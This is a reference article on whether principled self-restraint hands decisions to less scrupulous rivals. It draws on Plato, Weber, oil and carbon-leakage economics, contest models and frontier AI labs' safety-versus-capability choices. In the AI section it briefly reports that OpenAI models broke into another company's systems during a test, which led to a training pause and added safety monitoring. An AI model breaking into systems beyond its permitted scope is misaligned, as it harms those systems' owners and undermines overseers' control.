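# Whether principled self-restraint cedes decisions to less scrupulous actors

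## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

People, companies and states exercise restraint when they give up something they could have had, such as profit, speed, a contract or an office, for the sake of a cause. An investor might sell profitable shares in coal mines, a candidate might turn down an industry's donations, or a company might hold back a product until it is safer. One objection is that restraint defeats itself, because whoever gives up money or position for a cause also gives up some power over what happens to that cause, and that power goes to people who care about it less. The objection comes up in arguments over divestment, arms exports and coalition politics, and in recent years over the development of artificial intelligence.

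Two more terms make the claim easier to state. A scrupulous actor is one that gives the cause in question more weight than its rivals do; the word implies no other merit, and a scrupulous actor may be incompetent or unpleasant. Influence is the share an actor has in deciding what happens to the cause, whether through money, market position, office, expertise or reputation. The claim is then a chain of three links:

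1. A scrupulous actor gives up other goals for the sake of its cause.
2. Those other goals are what bring influence over the cause.
3. Decisions about the cause therefore pass to actors who care less about it, and the cause suffers.

Each step in the argument can fail. The actor may be wrong about its own scruples. Most organisations think well of themselves, and a company that believes it is unusually careful for its industry may be about average, so the cause loses little if someone else decides. The sacrifice may also be smaller than it looks, as when a firm drops a loss-making product on ethical grounds and gives up nothing it could have used.

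Giving something up doesn't reduce a person's influence over a cause when the thing given up had little bearing on it. A doctor who keeps tobacco shares out of her pension may lose some return, but her say over smoking policy rests on what she knows about lungs. In other cases restraint increases influence, because people listen to someone who has given something up for a belief.

As for the last link, decisions do not have to pass to anyone worse. Perhaps nobody takes up the abandoned activity, or the successor cares just as much, or a law leaves the successor little to decide. And where decisions do pass to someone worse, it is a further question whether the cause ends up worse off overall, since the restraint presumably did some good of its own. Suppose that good is *g*. Let *d* be the harm to the cause if all of the actor's influence went to its less scrupulous rivals, and *s* the fraction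 of that influence which the restraint actually costs. Restraint then leaves the cause worse off than no restraint would have, which is what backfire means, when

*s* × *d* > *g*.

If the direct good of restraint is 10 units and the full handover would do 50 units of harm, the actor has to lose more than a fifth of its influence before its restraint backfires. The formula is crude because it assumes that harm rises in proportion to the influence lost and that the direct good can be measured in the same units. But it shows that restraint can reduce an actor's influence without backfiring, a distinction that is easy to miss.

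### Older versions

The idea is old, although the best-known early versions each contain only part of it. In Plato's *Republic* (347a–d), Socrates argues that ruling benefits the ruled and not the ruler, so people want some kind of wage before they will do it. Most accept money or honour, but good men want neither. They rule to avoid the penalty for refusing, and "the chief penalty is to be governed by someone worse". They accept office as a necessary evil, because they can find nobody better, or even as good, to hand it to.

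Socrates then adds that in a city of only good men, people would compete to stay out of office as eagerly as they now compete to get in. So the penalty depends on who the alternatives are. The man who refuses office bears the penalty himself, because he has to live under the worse ruler. He refuses because he doesn't want the trouble, rather than as a sacrifice for a cause. Popular versions leave out most of this. The quotation site WIST records several, including "The price of apathy is to be ruled by evil men." Paul Shorey's translation of Plato has "worse" instead of "evil", which compares the candidates, and Plato's good men are reluctant, not apathetic.

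Plato does not explain why a good person who does seek power should fail to keep it. Machiavelli offers a reason in *The Prince*, written in 1513. In chapter 15 he warns that anyone who tries to be good "in all regards" will be ruined, because so many people around him are not good. A prince who wants to keep his position must therefore learn how not to be good, and use that knowledge or not as necessity requires. On this account, sacrifice leads to lost influence because competitors who accept fewer limits have more options and, over time, win.

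Machiavelli's claim is narrower than its reputation suggests. He is talking about being good in every respect, and he tells the prince to avoid even the harmless vices if he can. He judges a vice or virtue by whether it would cost the prince his state. The only goal the chapter considers is the prince's own preservation. An argument against restraint would also need the premise that the prince's rule is better for someone or something than his successor's would be, and Machiavelli does not argue that there.

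Max Weber's *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) contains the whole chain, including the cause. The German sociologist gave it as a lecture to students in Munich shortly after Germany's defeat and revolution. Weber contrasted an "ethic of ultimate ends", whose followers do what they believe is right and leave the results to God or the world, with an "ethic of responsibility", whose followers answer for the foreseeable results of their actions, including those that come about through other people's failings. His example of the first is a syndicalist, a revolutionary trade unionist. Showing him that his protest will strengthen reactionary forces and deepen the oppression of his own class will not sway him, because his aim is to keep the flame of protest alive. The gospel commands people not to resist evil, but Weber thought a politician must resist it by force or share the responsibility when it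 wins.

Weber also drew an example from German party politics. The Social Democrats before the war were a party of principle and did not want to "stain itself" by taking part in the bourgeois political order. The Catholic Centre party also held back, but because it feared remaining a minority with few jobs to hand out. In Weber's account, the two parties together made parliamentary government impossible, leaving professional politicians with neither power nor responsibility while career officials claimed the cabinet posts. This is close to a pure example of the claim, though Weber also attributed parliament's weakness to the strength of the German civil service.

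Another passage in Weber suggests an alternative to self-restraint. The gospel tells the rich young man to give away everything he has, and Weber points out that this command applies whether or not others comply. A politician, he remarked, will find it socially senseless unless everyone has to do it, and will propose a tax. A common rule of this kind weakens the objection to self-restraint because it binds every competitor at once, so nobody gains an advantage by ignoring it.

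People who quote Weber for the claim often leave out his qualifications. He thought that holding on to power could also endanger the cause. A leader needs a following, the following wants revenge or spoils, and what the leader achieves depends more on their motives than on his. Vanity also tempts him to enjoy power for its own sake. So an actor who avoids restraint to keep influence may no longer be the scrupulous one by the time that influence matters. Weber also denied that anyone can prescribe which of the two ethics a person should follow, or when. He was moved by the mature person who takes full responsibility for consequences and still at some point says "Here I stand; I can do no other." He concluded that the two ethics supplement each other.

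### How restraint loses influence, and how it can gain it

A person who holds back can lose influence in at least four ways, which can occur separately. Neither Machiavelli nor Weber explains in general terms how this happens.

When one actor gives up an activity, others may take it over. For example, a bank stops lending to a mine, and the mine carries on with a loan from another bank that asks fewer questions. The replacement rate is the fraction of the abandoned activity that others take over.

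The actor may lose a contest, such as an election, a tender or a race to market, and the winner then makes the decisions. How much the actor loses through a sacrifice depends on the contest's decisiveness, meaning how strongly a small advantage in resources or speed raises the chance of winning. Suppose two firms spend equally and split a market in proportion to their spending. If one cuts its spending by a tenth, its share falls from 50 per cent to about 47. If the bigger spender took the whole market instead, the same cut would leave that firm with nothing.

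When people who object to an organisation's decisions leave, they lose influence over it and the organisation becomes less scrupulous on average, even if no outside rival gains anything. An engineer who resigns over a weapons project can no longer object to it in meetings, and a shareholder who sells gives up a vote. Economists and political scientists call this the choice between exit (leaving or selling) and voice (staying and pressing for change).

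Finally, the sacrifice may put onlookers off. Someone who gives up flying or meat can seem to reproach everyone who has not, or can make the cause seem to demand more than ordinary people are willing to give. Fewer people may then want to join, even if the actor keeps all its money and its office.

Restraint can also add to an actor's influence, because others may copy it or trust the actor more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes both effects at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, calls the process a "Race to the Top". He writes that published safety techniques can spread to other companies. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a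 similar effect with customers. Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, and he offers recollection rather than data. He also concedes that although a leading company can do more to pull others up, being ahead speeds up the whole field.

Unlike copying, trust can grow even if nobody else changes their behaviour. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, a forum post by an OpenAI employee, describes a difficulty that people who want AI to be safe face in earning trust. They raise money and seek positions in governments and companies, perhaps for good reasons, but outsiders find it hard to distinguish this from ordinary self-interest, which often leads to the same outcomes. If that is right, gathering influence for a cause can itself reduce trust. Giving something up is at least a signal that a purely self-interested actor would be less willing to send.

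### The choice between safety and capability

In AI, the claim concerns a small number of frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-resourced are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI accounted for around 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that all of these developers together probably accounted for less than half. Capability work makes models able to do more. Safety work includes testing models for dangerous abilities, training them to behave as intended, monitoring them and guarding them against theft or misuse.

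Safety work and the development of new models compete for chips, researchers and time. A chip running safety tests can't also be training the next model. Many researchers are good at both kinds of work but can't do both at once, and rivals carry on while a company tests carefully. In August 2026, after its models had broken into another company's systems during a test, OpenAI stopped one form of training on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the company's new monitoring also added about a fifth to the computing needed for the work it covered, which OpenAI promised not to bill to customers. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its research and development computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes in *Anthropic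 Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. That estimate covers only one week at one company, which is little to generalise from, and it depends on what the company counts as safety work.

A laboratory can get computing power for safety research without taking it from capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Taking computing power from customers gives them less service but does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also postpones the better services that new models would bring. In one calibration, development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and early safety work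 using computing power taken from customers lowers that chance to 51 per cent. This result depends on Gan's assumptions and is not a forecast. Customers also bring in revenue, so a developer that protects its research by taking computing power from them may still lose commercial influence.

Safety and capability are not always opposed. A model that follows instructions reliably is safer in some respects and also easier to sell, and Gan allows for safety work that advances capability. When the two conflict, a developer that puts safety first gives up some speed or income, and the old objection applies directly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a present-day version of that objection. It says that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company adds that this situation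 has not yet arisen.

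## When one party holds back, how much of the gap do others fill?

Suppose an actor gives up one unit of some activity, such as a tonne of coal, that would have done harm *h*. Others respond by adding *r* units, each of which does harm *H*. Here *r* is the replacement rate, and total harm changes by

*rH* − *h*.

Restraint backfires when *r* > *h*/*H*. This is a special case of the condition *s* × *d* > *g*, in which the influence lost is the share of the activity that others take over.

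If rivals do twice as much harm per unit, restraint increases total harm when they replace more than half of what the actor gives up. At a replacement rate of 0.6, they add 1.2*h* of harm for the *h* that the actor removed, a net increase of 20 per cent of *h*. At a rate of 0.3, harm falls by 40 per cent of *h*. People who say "someone else will do it anyway" are claiming that the replacement rate, *r*, is about one. Even if they are right, restraint makes things worse only if rivals are more harmful per unit, and makes no difference if they are equally harmful.

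### Where the replacement rate comes from

For a market with a few large firms, economists often use a model called Cournot competition. Each firm chooses how much to produce, taking its rivals' output as given, and total output sets the price. Let the price be *a* − *bX*, where *X* is total output, and let every firm have the same constant cost *c* per unit. A rival producing *x* makes the most profit when *a* − *bX* − *bx* = *c*, or

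*x* = (*a* − *c*)/*b* − *X*.

So whenever total output falls by one unit, each rival wants to produce one unit more. Now let one firm cut its output by a unit, and call the resulting fall in total output *t*. Each of its *m* rivals adds *t*, so *t* = 1 − *mt*, which gives *t* = 1/(*m* + 1). The rivals' combined addition is the replacement rate:

*r* = *m*/(*m* + 1).

When one party cuts its output, a single rival replaces half of the cut, and four rivals together replace 80 per cent. Total output still falls because the price rises and customers buy less. Restraint therefore backfires only if a single rival is more than twice as harmful as the party holding back, or if four rivals are more than 25 per cent more harmful.

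Partial replacement doesn't depend on the straight-line demand curve. *Welfare Analysis of Horizontal Mergers*, Georgiadis's lecture notes on a 1990 model by Farrell and Shapiro, shows that under fairly general conditions a firm offsets some, but not all, of a change in its rivals' output. Rivals replace less if their marginal costs rise as they expand. For example, if an extra unit raises a rival's marginal cost by as much as it lowers the market price, one rival replaces a third of the cut instead of half.

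In a competitive market with many producers, the replacement rate depends on elasticities, which measure the percentage change in quantity when the price rises by 1 per cent. Taking a unit off the market pushes the price up. Other producers then supply more and customers use less, and the two responses together close the gap. If *η* is the elasticity of supply and *ε* the elasticity of demand, ignoring its minus sign, then

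*r* = *η*/(*η* + *ε*).

When customers and other producers are equally responsive to price, the other producers replace half of what is withheld. They replace all of it only if customers ignore the price or if they can supply unlimited amounts at the current price.

Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) applied this formula to oil in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*. They say basic economics contradicts one argument for drilling in the United States, that foreign producers would replace every barrel left in the ground. They combined published elasticities with emissions data on 586 oil and gas fields, and ran 1.53 million simulations to allow for uncertainty in both. In their central estimates, retiring a barrel cuts world emissions by 40 to 50 per cent of what that barrel would have caused. Emissions fell in nearly 99 per cent of the simulations.

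The emissions saved by leaving oil in the ground also depend on which oil replaces it. A barrel from the Canadian oil sands causes about 650 kilograms of emissions, measured as carbon dioxide. Not producing it saves about 350 kilograms if the replacement comes from a typical mix of fields, and about 280 if it comes from other oil sands. The second figure implies that others replace a little under 60 per cent of the oil. Total emissions can rise if the oil left in the ground is relatively clean and its replacement is dirty, but this generally requires an unlikely substitution, such as oil sands alone replacing light oil.

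These figures come from a model, since nobody can observe which wells pumped more because another one closed. They assume that the retired field was profitable. If it would have shut anyway, its owner has given up nothing and emissions do not change. The figures also do not apply to an owner who sells a field to another operator, since the oil still reaches the market.

Replacement also takes time. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz removed about 15 per cent of the world's oil supply, and the American benchmark price rose from $61 a barrel to a peak of $115. *What the Iran War Teaches Us about the Price Elasticity of Oil* (Kilian and Patel, 2026) found that American shale output barely changed in the first month or the first quarter, although shale producers have a reputation for responding quickly to prices. Stored oil can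 fill part of a gap sooner than new production can. Other producers may therefore replace little of the oil lost in a short pause, but they have time to drill when a withdrawal is permanent.

### When one country cuts pollution alone

Countries can also respond to each other's restraint even if prices don't change. When one country cuts a pollutant that affects everyone, the others suffer less damage, so they gain less from further cuts of their own. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, modelled a country that cuts more than its narrow self-interest would justify. His conclusion depends on whether the countries then bargain.

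When countries don't negotiate and one makes an extra cut in emissions, the others cut less, but they offset only part of the extra cut, so total emissions fall. *Unilateral Emissions Abatement* (Sturm and Weimann, 2004) gives an example with five countries. The leader cuts emissions by 10 more units, and each of the other four cuts by one unit less. The others therefore offset four of the 10 units, a replacement rate of 0.4, and the total cut grows by six units.

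If a country cuts its emissions before negotiations, total emissions can end up higher than if it had waited. The other countries will benefit from the early cut even if the talks fail, so they have less to fear from failure and can hold out for easier terms. The final agreement may then require smaller cuts overall. This can happen even if the other countries are no dirtier, because a tonne of the pollutant does the same harm wherever it comes from. The market models leave out the early mover's loss of bargaining power.

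Hoel deliberately set aside the possibility that others might follow a good example. *Unilateral actions* (Brandt 2003) shows how Hoel's result can reverse when countries are unsure what cuts will cost. If costs are similar everywhere and one country learns that they are low, a large cut can reveal this to the others, who may then cut more, in effect making the replacement rate negative. Brandt adds that the country most likely to go first is the one most optimistic about how the others will respond, and it will often be disappointed.

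### Estimates of carbon leakage

Climate policy has produced the largest body of evidence on replacement. Carbon leakage is the rise in emissions elsewhere that a climate policy causes, usually expressed as a percentage of the cut at home. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, distinguish this substitution through markets from the free-riding in Hoel's model and from the effects of changes in income. Because the percentage measures emissions on both sides, it already accounts for dirtier rivals. It corresponds to *rH*/*h*, and a policy backfires when leakage exceeds 100 per cent.

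Most estimates are well below that. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed research on schemes that cap emissions and let companies trade permits. Across 25 modelling studies, leakage averaged 27 per cent and ranged from about −8 to 90 per cent. A negative figure means emissions elsewhere fell as well, for instance because cleaner technology spread. Leakage was about five percentage points lower for every additional 10 per cent of world emissions that a scheme covered. One model in the review put leakage through lost competitiveness at 28 per cent if the European Union acted alone and 3 per cent if China joined.

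Leakage is harder to find in observed data. Chen and colleagues pooled three studies of international trade and found no significant leakage. Most research of this kind covers the early years of the European scheme, when governments gave vulnerable industries free permits, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a stricter policy. Four studies of investment did find a significant shift towards places outside the schemes. Electricity crosses American state borders easily, and leakage from California's scheme was 45 per cent in one model. Another study estimated 42 per cent where gas replaced coal in the United States, but higher coal exports and gas production might push the full figure above 100 per cent.

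*How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) uses a gravity model, a standard statistical method for explaining how much countries trade with each other, to estimate leakage from trade data on 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. Median leakage was about 3 per cent. The average was 14 per cent because leakage was much higher in a minority of cases, especially in basic metals and small open economies.

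*Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage* (Babiker, 2005) is the best-known study to find that emissions elsewhere can rise by more than the original cut, with leakage as high as 130 per cent. In its model, a few large firms compete and their unit costs fall as they grow, so production that moves abroad can become cheaper there and attract more production. The United Nations climate panel's *Fourth Assessment Report* (IPCC, 2007) says Babiker's estimates ranged from 25 to 130 per cent depending on the assumptions, which included identical products from every country. The report cites other studies suggesting that real conditions make such extreme outcomes unlikely.

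Leakage rates for whole countries may be a poor guide to what happens when a single company holds back. A steelmaker that turns down an order may have a competitor in the next town with spare capacity and the same costs, so the replacement rate could be much higher than 27 per cent.

### When one builder is enough

Replacement rates suit activities measured in quantities, such as barrels or tonnes, but some things have to happen only once. If one laboratory publishes the recipe for a dangerous virus, it makes little difference how many others decided not to. The same is true of a technology that spreads after one company builds it. If somebody is bound to build it eventually, one actor's restraint changes who builds it and when, but not whether it gets built.

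Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why someone is likely to go ahead with a harmful project even if everyone means well. Suppose the project's true value is −1. Each of *N* actors makes an independent estimate of that value, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. An actor working alone makes this mistake about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of *N* actors makes it is

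1 − 0.84<sup>*N*</sup>,

which is about a half for four actors and 82 per cent for ten. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

In this model, if one of four actors commits to holding back, the chance that the project goes ahead falls from about 50 to 40 per cent. If one of ten does so, it falls only from 82 to 79 per cent. The actors all care equally about the common good, so the decision passes to the one who most overestimates the project's value rather than to the least scrupulous. An actor who wants to build something before someone worse does might be the one overestimating its value.

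Bostrom and colleagues recommend that each actor ask what the project would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful. In one of their examples, a lone actor should go ahead whenever it estimates the project's value above zero, but each of two actors should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each of four for an estimate of 1. The group could also vote or defer to an existing law. They acknowledge that this advice might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, and that defiant individuals have often done good. They also point out that restraint can be a mistake when a project needs everybody's consent, because the most pessimistic actor can block something worthwhile.

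If restraint only postpones a technology, its value depends on the delay. Let *T* be the delay in years, *v* the harm that each extra year of preparation prevents, and *D* the extra harm from having a less careful builder. Restraint helps the cause when

*T* × *v* > *D*.

If a year of preparation prevents 5 units of harm and the less careful builder adds 12, the delay has to last more than 2.4 years to reduce harm overall. A single actor usually can't choose *T* freely. If its nearest rival is six months behind, holding back gains at most six months, unless the rival changes pace in response, as it may in models of AI competition. The extra time also does little good if nobody uses it to prepare.

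In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause a huge explosion. He vowed to tell nobody, although he assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments. When war broke out he feared a German bomb and confided in his colleagues, which, according to Bostrom et al., started Britain's atomic bomb project. His silence had delayed the project by months at most. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

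American microbiologists achieved more with a short pause in the 1970s. In mid-1974, a large group of them agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety together. Many of the people who could have taken over the research stopped too, and the pause held until February 1975, when they met at Asilomar and agreed on common guidelines for resuming the work.

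## How much can a group sacrifice before it loses the power to help its cause?

Replacement rates apply to activities that rivals can take over piece by piece. In an election, a lawsuit or a battle for control of a company, how much a sacrifice hurts the cause depends instead on how much it lowers the chance of winning.

Economists represent such struggles with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's effort into a probability of victory. The most common one comes from Gordon Tullock, who was studying how people spend money to win favours from governments. If two sides commit resources *A* and *B*, the first wins with probability

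*A*<sup>*m*</sup>/(*A*<sup>*m*</sup> + *B*<sup>*m*</sup>).

The exponent *m* measures how decisive the contest is. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, illustrates the simplest case, *m* = 1, with two parties that buy advertising. A party that pays for 60 per cent of the advertising has a 60 per cent chance of taking office. A side with 10 per cent more resources than its rival wins 52 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 57 per cent when it is 3, and 87 per cent when it is 20. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain in *Contest Functions* that the contest is close to a lottery when *m* is near zero, and that the bigger spender's chance of winning approaches certainty as *m* grows without limit.

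### A sacrifice curve

The following example is this reference's own illustration, with no data behind it. Two groups with equal resources compete for a prize, such as control of a government's budget. One group spends a share *x* of whatever it controls on its cause, and the other spends nothing on it. The first group therefore has 1 − *x* left to compete with, against its rival's 1. If it wins, a share *x* of the prize goes to the cause. If it loses, the cause gets nothing. With *m* = 1, the group wins with probability (1 − *x*)/(2 − *x*), so the share of the prize that the cause can expect is

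*x*(1 − *x*)/(2 − *x*).

| Share given up (*x*) | Chance of winning, *m* = 1 | Cause can expect | Chance of winning, *m* = 3 | Cause can expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 0.05 | 42% | 0.04 |
| 31% | 41% | 0.13 | 25% | 0.077 |
| 59% | 29% | 0.17 | 6% | 0.04 |
| 80% | 17% | 0.13 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

With *m* = 1, the cause does best when the group gives up 59 per cent of its resources. Up to that point, the cause gains more from the bigger share than it loses from the lower chance of victory. Beyond it, each sacrifice leaves the cause with less, and a group that gives up everything is certain to lose. If resources enter to the third power, the cause does best at 31 per cent, and a group that still gives up 59 per cent gets its cause only half of what it could have had.

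Giving too much is wasteful here, but it does not backfire, since the cause would also get nothing if the group gave nothing. That changes if the rival would do damage. Let *D* be the harm from the rival's victory, on a scale where 1 is the good of spending the whole prize on the cause. With *m* = 1, restraint backfires when

*x* > 1 − *D*/2.

If the rival would do as much harm as the whole prize could do good, the group does best to sacrifice 27 per cent of its resources, and sacrificing more than half backfires. If the rival would do twice that harm, any sacrifice backfires.

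The example also leaves out the good that money does immediately. A charity that pays for vaccinations before an election protects people whoever wins. Suppose the rival is harmless, the prize is *K* times the group's own resources, and money does as much good before the contest as after it. With *m* = 1, the best share to spend on the cause is then 2 − √(2*K*/(*K* + 1)), or 65 per cent when *K* is 10. If the prize is no larger than the group's own resources, the group should spend everything on the cause and let the rival win.

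A group that starts ahead can give up more. With three times its rival's resources, and *m* = 1 again, it does best by giving up two thirds. A good case can also make up for a lack of money. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) models contests of persuasion, such as lawsuits, with a term that can favour the side closer to the truth. A group that gives up half its resources keeps an even chance if the sacrifice makes its remaining spending twice as persuasive. But truth doesn't always have the advantage. Skaperdas and Vaidya point to lobbying by the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which deliberately produced misinformation.

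A rule that binds both groups changes the result more than any of this. If both have to give up 59 per cent, each still wins half the time, and the cause gets 0.59 of the prize instead of the expected 0.17 without the rule.

### How far to trust the curve

In Tullock's formula, a side with no resources loses to any opponent that has some. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, thought this unrealistic for many conflicts. A country that surrenders may keep something, because the victor has to spend effort finding and seizing everything. Hirshleifer's alternative depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts:

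1/(1 + *e*<sup>*k*(*B* − *A*)</sup>),

where *k* does the job of *m*. The ratio suits an open battlefield with full information, and the difference suits struggles with refuges, poor information and victors who tire or get distracted.

Suppose each group in the worked example starts with 100 units and *k* is 0.02, one of the values Hirshleifer plots. The cause's expected share of the prize then peaks at 0.14, when the group gives up 64 per cent of its units. A group that gives up everything still wins 12 per cent of the time, so its cause can expect 0.12, nearly as much. With *k* at 0.04, the peak falls to 32 per cent, and a group that gives up everything has less than a 2 per cent chance of winning.

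Nobody knows how decisive most real contests are, although researchers have calibrated some models of competition between AI laboratories. Theorists usually set *m* at 1 or less, but Skaperdas and Vaidya explain that they do so to guarantee a convenient kind of equilibrium. Jia and colleagues describe why *m* is so difficult to estimate from data. Researchers rarely observe effort, so they use stand-ins such as troop numbers or casualties, which miss morale and intelligence. Results also affect effort. Basketball teams ease off once they have secured a playoff place or lost all hope of one, so Jia dropped games played after 31 March from an analysis of the American professional league. The leading formulas also fit the data so similarly that it is hard to tell which is right. For these reasons, a group can't use the curve to work out where its own limit lies, even though the curve shows that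 a limit exists.

Both sides in the example also spend everything they have left on the contest, but real rivals have other uses for their money. In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), Hirshleifer argued that poorer contenders have reason to invest relatively more in a struggle and often gain on richer ones. The richer side pulls further ahead only if the conflict is decisive enough. A group that has given a lot away may therefore recover some of its lost chance of winning by committing a larger share of what remains.

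### Small losses that compound

Many contests have no final round, and what matters is who grows faster. Take a group that starts with half of all resources and grows 3 percentage points a year more slowly than everyone else. With continuous growth, its share after *t* years is

1/(1 + *e*<sup>0.03*t*</sup>),

which is 29 per cent after 30 years and 5 per cent after 100. Even a group that starts with 90 per cent of all resources is down to half after 73 years.

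A single gift does far less damage than a lasting gap in growth. If a group gives away 30 per cent of its resources once, its share falls from 50 to 41 per cent and stays there if both sides then grow equally fast. If the group instead grows 3 percentage points a year more slowly than the other side, its share falls to 41 per cent in 12 years and keeps falling.

A group's wealth can grow even as its share of the total shrinks. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and both earn 5 per cent a year, but the scrupulous one spends 3 per cent of its wealth each year on the cause. After 30 years it is 82 per cent richer and has given away 1.2 times its original fortune, but it holds only 29 per cent of the total. That is a success if the cause is buying mosquito nets, but the group has lost ground if the cause is a law that the richest side can block. The calculation assumes that the gap in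 growth persists, and few such gaps last a century, because leaders make mistakes and followers copy the leaders.

### Whether competition wears scruples away

Unlike the scrupulous actors discussed so far, who kept their scruples and lost power, a firm under pressure might give up its scruples to keep its power. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, assumes that business owners value ethical conduct but, as with most things people value, spend less on it when their income falls. If a rival cuts its costs through a practice that people condemn, prices fall, which reduces the owner's income and therefore the owner's willingness to pay for ethical conduct.

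Shleifer applies this to five cases. Firms that hire children can charge less, so their competitors must hire children too or risk going out of business. Bribes that reduce a firm's taxes or tariffs spread in the same way. Bribes for permits that a firm should get anyway raise its costs, so the firm has a reason to complain. But where officials buy their posts, honest candidates can't afford the posts.

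Two more cases come from the technology bubble around 2000. A company with an inflated share price could raise money cheaply and buy other companies with its shares, so companies had reason to pay heavily for executives who could excite investors, and to report flattering profits. A company that refused to do this might have been taken over by one that did. In the last case, universities that compete for staff and students take on commercial sport and research, which brings in revenue instead of cutting costs.

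These cases show how competition could spread a practice that people usually blame on greed, but Shleifer does not measure how much competition and greed each contribute. He also does not treat every condemned practice as harmful. He notes that some poor families send children to work because the alternative is malnutrition.

Shleifer doubts that persuasion can do much against competition. Protests may work on Nike, which earns extra profit from its brand, or on the wealthiest universities, but a subcontractor with no profit to spare can't afford to meet protesters' demands. He expects regulation to struggle too, especially where the state is weak. He is still hopeful, because competition makes societies richer, and richer societies are willing to pay more for ethical behaviour, both privately and through government enforcement. Their ideas of what is ethical also tend to become less tribal.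 This may help the cause eventually, but too late for the shoemaker who refused to hire children and went bankrupt before customers were rich enough to pay more for ethically made shoes.

Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, argue that fiercer competition need not make firms less ethical at all. In a simplified version of their model, a supplier charges *p* for something that costs *c* to make. Ethical conduct is worth *w* per unit to the supplier's conscience and costs the buyer *f*, so buyers behave as if the price were *q* = *p* + *f*. If they buy a quantity *Q*(*q*), the supplier's total benefit is

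(*q* − *c* + *w* − *f*) × *Q*(*q*).

Ethical conduct is therefore worthwhile whenever *w* is greater than *f*. If a supplier values acting ethically at €3 a unit, and buyers lose €2 a unit as a result, the supplier can cut the price by €2 and still be €1 better off on each sale. Competition changes *Q*, the function for how buyers respond to price, but it doesn't affect the comparison between *w* and *f*. Shleifer reaches a different result because in his account *w* shrinks as the owner gets poorer. Dewatripont and Tirole discuss evidence for their theory but call for more.

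Dewatripont and Tirole's result depends on flexible prices. It fails when a regulator fixes what taxis, notaries or doctors may charge, or when a supplier can't cut its price further without making a loss. Highly ethical suppliers and non-profits may reach that point while their rivals are still profitable, and they end up imitating those rivals in markets where customers prefer the less ethical product. Dewatripont and Tirole would rather shield such suppliers from intense competition than weaken competition everywhere. The two papers differ on competition in general, but in both, a firm is most likely to give up its scruples when it has no profit to spare.

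### Copying rivals now and giving later

A group that cares about the long run can also postpone the sacrifice. In the worked example, a group that puts everything into competing and gives the whole prize to the cause if it wins can expect to deliver 0.5 to the cause, whatever the value of *m*. That is almost three times the best result from giving at a steady rate.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, generalized the idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from games like noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a sure way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method. Christiano applied this to competition with AI systems whose goals people don't share. He assumed that whatever such a system could do to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources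 could do too, and gain about as much. They could decide later how to use it.

Christiano's 2013 essay *Why might the future be good?* suggests that people who care about the future could even gain influence relative to others. Patient investors earn higher returns and eventually hold much of the wealth. If such a group starts with half the wealth, spends 1 percentage point less of it each year than its rivals, and otherwise does equally well, it will hold 73 per cent after a century. In politics, it can use its influence to shape what government looks like in 100 years instead of winning today's arguments.

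This reply accepts much of the objection, because it advises the group to delay sacrifice until its power is secure. It also works only if the group still cares about its cause by then. With *m* = 1, waiting beats giving at the best steady rate only if the chance that the group will still care is above 34 per cent. If the group has a 1 per cent risk of ceasing to care each year, that chance stays above 34 per cent for about 107 years.

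Christiano's essay acknowledges that children don't simply inherit their parents' values, and that a foundation slowly drifts towards the values of the people it can hire. He thought machines might change this if their makers could set the machines' values directly. *Should we expect the future to be good* challenges every step of his argument: that people who care about the long run will gain disproportionate influence, that they share Christiano's values, and that the future will be good if both are true. It concludes that we should be deeply uncertain. *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, questions whether standing apart is the best way to gain influence. Where alliances compete fiercely, a person may achieve more by joining a strong one, though presumably they would have to make some compromises.

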